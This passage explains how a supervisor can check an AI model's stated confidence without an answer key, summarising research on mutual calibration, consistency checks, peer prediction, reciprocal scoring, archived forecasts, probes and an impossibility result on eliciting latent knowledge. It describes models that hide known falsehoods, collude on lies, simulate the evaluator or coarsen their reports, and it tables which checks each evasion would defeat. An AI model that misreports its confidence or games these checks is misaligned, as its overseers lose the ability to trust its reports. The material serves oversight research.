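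High stated confidence gives the supervisor some protection even against such a model. Known falsehoods count as errors, so if the model is calibrated, they can make up at most 10% of its answers at 90% confidence and 1% at 99%. The nine truths and one falsehood in Evans and colleagues' example reach the 10% limit exactly. At 50% confidence, up to half of the answers could be known falsehoods, with the rest known truths. Even at 99%, the supervisor still has to find out whether the answer she is about to act on is one of the known falsehoods.

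## Checking stated confidence when no answer is available

The tests described so far require knowing the correct answers to at least some questions. When no answer is available, a supervisor can compare the model's stated confidence with another model's confidence, the same model's answers to related questions, or signals from inside the model. These comparisons rest on assumptions that she can't test on the question itself. She can also record the stated confidence and wait for an answer.

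### A weaker model as a reference

Suppose a strong model estimates the chance that each investment on a long list will double in value. It gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance, which implies that 40% of the whole list will double. A weaker model gives every investment a 50% chance, which implies that half will double, so the two models can't both be calibrated. Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Calibration without Ground Truth* to introduce a check that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They call two models mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. If no such pattern exists, at least one model is miscalibrated. A supervisor who trusts the weaker model can then conclude that the stronger one is miscalibrated.

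She can then correct the strong model by changing its numbers as little as possible to remove the contradiction. The new numbers for the two halves must average 50%, and under the Brier score the closest such pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%. If half of the investments really do double, this change lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two halves. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strictly proper scoring rule that meets a mild smoothness condition, the expected loss falls by at least the distance between the old numbers and the new ones, measured in the units of that rule.

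The corrected numbers may still be far off, because the weak model's forecasts would look the same whether the true rates were 50% in both halves or 0% in one and 100% in the other.

The guarantee also depends on the weak model being calibrated on these same questions. If a share r of the investments doubles, the correction improves the Brier score by 0.2r − 0.09. That is a gain of 0.01 if r is 50%, no change if it is 45%, and a loss of 0.01 if it is 40%. In the last case, the strong model was already right about how many investments would double. Kong and colleagues show that the harm from an imperfect reference is limited by the reference's calibration error multiplied by the size of the correction.

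They tested the method on open models that come in two versions. The base version, which has only learned to predict text, served as the reference. The "instruct" version has had further training to follow instructions, which usually makes it more accurate but more overconfident. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, not by the models' stated confidence. The table gives ECE on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA. The last column shows results for temperature scaling, a standard correction that requires an answer key.

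| Model and questions | Base version | Instruct version | Corrected without answers | Corrected with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.033 | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.060 | 0.139 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.018 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
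| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

The correction lowered ECE in every row and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. But a well-calibrated reference did not ensure a large improvement. LLaMA's base version had the lowest calibration error in the table on MMLU-Redux, yet the corrected model was still badly overconfident on that benchmark. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, ECE on the same questions fell only from 0.374 to 0.349. The method removes only the miscalibration that contradicts the reference, so a model consistent with the reference can still be very overconfident.

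The researchers had an answer key, so they could confirm that the base versions were better calibrated. A supervisor can't do that on unresolvable questions. She would have to assume that the weak model's calibration carries over from checked questions, which she couldn't assume about the strong model. That may be safer to assume about a base model that no one has rewarded for its answers, but the weak model could still share the strong one's blind spots.

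### Consistency among related claims

A supervisor can also look for contradictions within a single model's answers. If a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one number is wrong, and she knows this before anyone votes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules of this kind. These are some of them:

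- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two.
- The probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both.

To measure how badly a model breaks a rule, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. For an event with stated probability a and its opposite with stated probability b, the profit is

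−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero if a + b = 1. Stating 50% and 60% gives a profit of 0.010, which the study treats as the threshold for a violation. Stating 99% and 11% gives a profit of 0.057, even though the total is also 110%, because a 10-point error matters more when one outcome is supposed to be nearly impossible.

The study applied the rules to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, and compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but weak for others. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always stating 50%.

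This correlation compares forecasters, so a supervisor can't use it to check whether a particular forecast is right. It is also weaker evidence once someone trains a forecaster to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities until they satisfy certain rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on the other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

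The choice of rules matters because a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten. It gives an event and its opposite 50% each, which correctly add up to 100%. It fails the rule about conditional probabilities. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%, but the model answers 50%. It also fails two other rules that relate several probabilities. A supervisor who tested only opposites and paraphrases would miss all three failures.

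A model that passes every rule may still be wrong about everything, since the rules only require its probabilities to be consistent with each other. To mislead an evaluator without breaking the rules, a model would need to keep its answers consistent across every related question she might ask, which becomes harder as she asks more. It could do this by answering as though it lacked some piece of information, because a forecaster with less information can still give consistent probabilities.

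### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction replaces the missing answer with other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (conference slides by Qiu, Carroll and Allen) explains the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, but those who say 3 are unlikely to foresee the answer 4. So a person who can't solve the puzzle can still work out who knows more by asking each person to predict the others' answers.

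In the full paper, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a score for language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely it is that one participant (the target) would give the answer it did, both before and after reading the answer of another participant (the source). The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

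If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source earns ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the source loses 0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn.

Under this score, honesty is an equilibrium. A participant that expects everyone else to answer honestly can't gain by lying, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start from the same prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the priors vary within limits and come from a single population, and there are enough participants and experts. Copies of one model would not provide the necessary variety.

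In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. However, three of the four participants were honest, which gave honest answers an advantage.

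Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive participants better when the expert was much weaker than they were. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer without the source, whereas a weak one has to rely on it, so a misleading answer makes the weak expert's prediction worse by a larger amount. The pattern also appeared when the participants came from different model families, and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

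The results for individual questions are weaker. An honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions when the expert was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when the expert had 3 billion. Performance also varied by subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical topics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Many unresolvable questions are more like humanities questions than mathematical ones.

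Deception can also score higher than honesty when enough participants are deceptive. This happened with Mistral-7B as the expert when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honesty mostly still scored higher. The theorems cover only a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem. The problem is serious for a supervisor whose participants are all versions of one model, because they might tell the same lie without coordinating. They might also make the same honest mistake and be rewarded for it.

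In the slides, Qiu and colleagues point out another gap: a model has no incentive to report information that only it has, because that information doesn't help anyone predict the other models. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information, but they call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. A supervisor who consults a model because it is more capable than the rest is likely to run into this problem.

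### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is a version of the same idea for human forecasters that deals directly with probabilities. Organizers divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it.

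The researchers first ran a randomized experiment on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a group with no incentive for accuracy. In a second study, forecasters with excellent records used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The researchers could not score this ranking in the same way, but they argue that it holds up well in hindsight.

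The method works only if forecasters expect each other to aim for the truth. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if they all agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the careful work, and that careful work always leads to the same number, then only the careful answer is stable. This is why the method calls for forecasters with strong records. Karger and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

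A forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it. If she has read an important article in a language nobody else knows, using it would only move her forecast away from the other group's median. The proposed remedy is again to use larger teams. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

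That remedy is unlikely to help with a model whose advantage comes from ability. Fifty weaker models may all miss a pattern that the strong one detects, and their failures are not independent. Suppose the strong model assigns a 90% probability to a plan being safe and predicts that the others will report 70%. Reciprocal scoring then gives it the best score for reporting 70%, which rewards it for leaving out the information the supervisor wanted.

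### Waiting for the answer

Some questions have no answer when the supervisor has to act but get one later. She can save the model's stated confidence, along with the date, the exact model version and the rule for deciding the outcome, and score it when the answer arrives. In 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so anyone who had saved earlier models' probabilities for them could now calculate a Brier score. Paleka and colleagues prepared a longer test of this kind, with 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve by the end of 2028. A supervisor can look for contradictions in these forecasts now and find out in 2028 whether the consistent forecasters were also the accurate ones.

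An archive also avoids the risk that the answers were in the training data, which arises when models are tested on past events. Researchers still need to watch for errors in resolving the questions, especially if another model decides the outcomes. The automated process that Paleka and colleagues used to resolve past questions had an error rate below 5%. The correction for a noisy answer key can handle such errors if they are random.

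A harder problem is that the conjectures settled first aren't a random sample. Suppose a model honestly gives each of 100 conjectures an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are. Refuting a false conjecture may take only one counterexample, so mathematicians might refute 15 of the 20 false ones within two years but prove only 20 of the 80 true ones. Of the 35 settled conjectures, 57% would be true, and a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 23 percentage points. The supervisor can avoid this by asking a question that has an answer on a fixed date, such as whether anyone will have published a proof by the end of 2028. The model then has to forecast the progress of mathematics as well as judge the conjecture, so its score is less informative about that judgment.

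Waiting also means that the supervisor learns about a model that is probably no longer in use. Her findings may still apply to its successors if their training was similar, and she can use them to test the other checks in this section. But they come too late to help with the original decision.

### Comparing stated confidence with internal signals

The remaining approach is to compare the confidence a model expresses with some other sign of how certain it is. Yona and colleagues compared how certain a model's answers sounded with how consistently it gave them.

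A supervisor could compare a model's stated confidence with how often it repeats an answer. Suppose she asks two questions 20 times each, and the model gives the same answer 19 times to the first but only 10 times to the second. If it states 70% confidence in both answers, its stated confidence doesn't reflect this difference in consistency. She can see this without an answer key, but she needs one to estimate how likely a repeated answer is to be correct. A model can also repeat a lie every time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily honest.

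Probes read the model's internal activations instead of its answers, so they are harder to fool with consistent lies. They still have to be trained on answers that have been checked for correctness, and they have mostly transferred poorly to new subjects. A probe may also pick up information the model holds but never uses in forming its answer.

Whether either signal measures belief is partly a philosophical question. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe two main positions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Representationalists think a belief is an internal representation, which a probe might be able to find. Dispositionalists think it is a pattern of behaviour, so they would find better evidence in a model's repeated answers and in the choices it makes when something depends on them. Other philosophers and researchers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language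 models at all, and warn against treating them as if they were people. Friedl and colleagues avoid taking sides by representing a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which a sufficiently capable system must have learned in some form.

A supervisor can use these signals without first settling whether the model is dishonest. If agreement or a probe predicts which of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right, the model has information that its stated confidence leaves out. The omission is dishonest only if the model could have reported that information.

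### An impossibility theorem

The paper by Friedl and colleagues is mainly about eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The aim is to train a capable AI system that honestly reports what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In this paper, an honest answer is the one the system considers most likely.

During training, an evaluator rewards the system when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. A system can do well by reporting what it believes or by reporting what the evaluator would believe. The paper calls the second kind of system the evaluation simulator. Both kinds give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right. For example, a system that learns to find software errors from an engineer's labels could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct.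 These predictions differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to see.

The paper proves two results:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce the simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that are equally capable in training.

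The second result holds because both systems earn the maximum reward on every training question, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them.

The first result applies to almost all environments in which the system makes one decision, its answer affects only its reward, and the best answers depend on how likely different conditions are. Both results assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. If a system's concepts were very different from ours, the problem would probably be harder.

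The second result shows only that training may produce a simulator. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and honesty might be the simpler solution to learn. The theorem doesn't establish whether it is, but it does rule out a guarantee of honesty based only on feedback about behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues restrict their results to plain assertions, such as "The sun is shining", but the argument for their second result also applies to stated probabilities. If the answer key is correct for every training question, then the probability that an answer is right equals the probability that the supervisor will mark it right. A proper scoring rule therefore can't distinguish a model that reports the first probability from one that reports the second.

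Most of the checks in this section share a limitation as training rewards because they depend only on what models output. Peer prediction makes honesty the best policy without an evaluator, but it may not escape this limitation. Friedl and colleagues distinguish rewarding honesty in a given situation, as an auction does, from training a system that stays honest when no reward is at stake. A model trained by peer prediction may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to say whatever helps an expert predict its peers.

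The theorem is less restrictive for checks used as tests. A supervisor who archives a model's answers can also archive her own best guesses. Suppose she later learns that she was wrong on 40 of 200 questions. A simulator would have agreed with her on all 40, while an honest model that knew more should have disagreed on at least some. A model that knew no more than she did would also have agreed, so disagreement is better evidence that a model is not simulating her than agreement is evidence that it is. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals, which the paper names as a direction for future work.

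### Which checks would catch a coarsened report

The earlier model believes 150 plans are 90% likely to be safe and another 150 are 50% likely, but it reports 70% for all 300. Suppose nobody can yet tell which plans are safe.

| Check | Would it catch the 70% reports? |
|---|---|
| Mutual calibration | No, if the reference is calibrated |
| Logical consistency | Only if the model contradicts itself on a related question |
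| Peer prediction | Only if other models know the difference and report it |
| Reciprocal scoring | No, and it rewards them if others are expected to say 70% |
| Delayed resolution | Only if the supervisor learns to tell the two kinds of plan apart |
| Internal signals | Yes, if the signal differs between the two kinds of plan |

Mutual calibration fails because of how it is defined. The stronger model's reports are calibrated, so if the weaker model is calibrated too, the real outcomes fit both. The formal check would therefore find no contradiction, even if the weaker model assigned 90% and 50% to the right plans. A supervisor comparing the two sets of numbers would notice, however, that the weaker model was making a distinction that the stronger one was not.

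Consistency checks depend on the reviewer asking the right question. Suppose a model has reported 70% confidence that each of several plans is safe, and the riskier plans all rely on one piece of software. The reviewer could ask how often plans that use this software are safe, and an answer of 50% would contradict the model's earlier reports. But the reviewer would have to suspect the software first, and a model that keeps its answers consistent would answer 70% to this question too.

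Suppose that, in peer prediction, a second model also knows which plans are riskier and honestly states 90% or 50%. An expert that can't tell the plans apart gives each of these reports a probability of one half. An honest report from the first model lets the expert predict the second model's report with near certainty and scores ln 2, or 0.69, per plan, while a report of 70% scores nothing. If the second model also says 70% every time, the first scores nothing whatever it says. The supervisor should therefore choose models from different developers that are capable enough to notice the same difference in risk.

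Once the outcomes are known, she can run the ordinary calibration test, which these reports pass. She may also learn from the failures what the unsafe plans had in common, and can then test calibration on all the archived plans that share that feature.

Internal signals are the most promising option, because they don't require her or any other model to have the same information as the model being checked. She could first test them on plans whose outcomes she has. If the plans rated 70% turn out safe 90% of the time when the signal is strong and 50% of the time when it is weak, the ratings leave out usable information. She could then see whether the signal also varies among plans with the same rating that she can't check. If it doesn't, either the model doesn't distinguish between those plans or the signal has stopped working, and she can't tell which without the outcomes.
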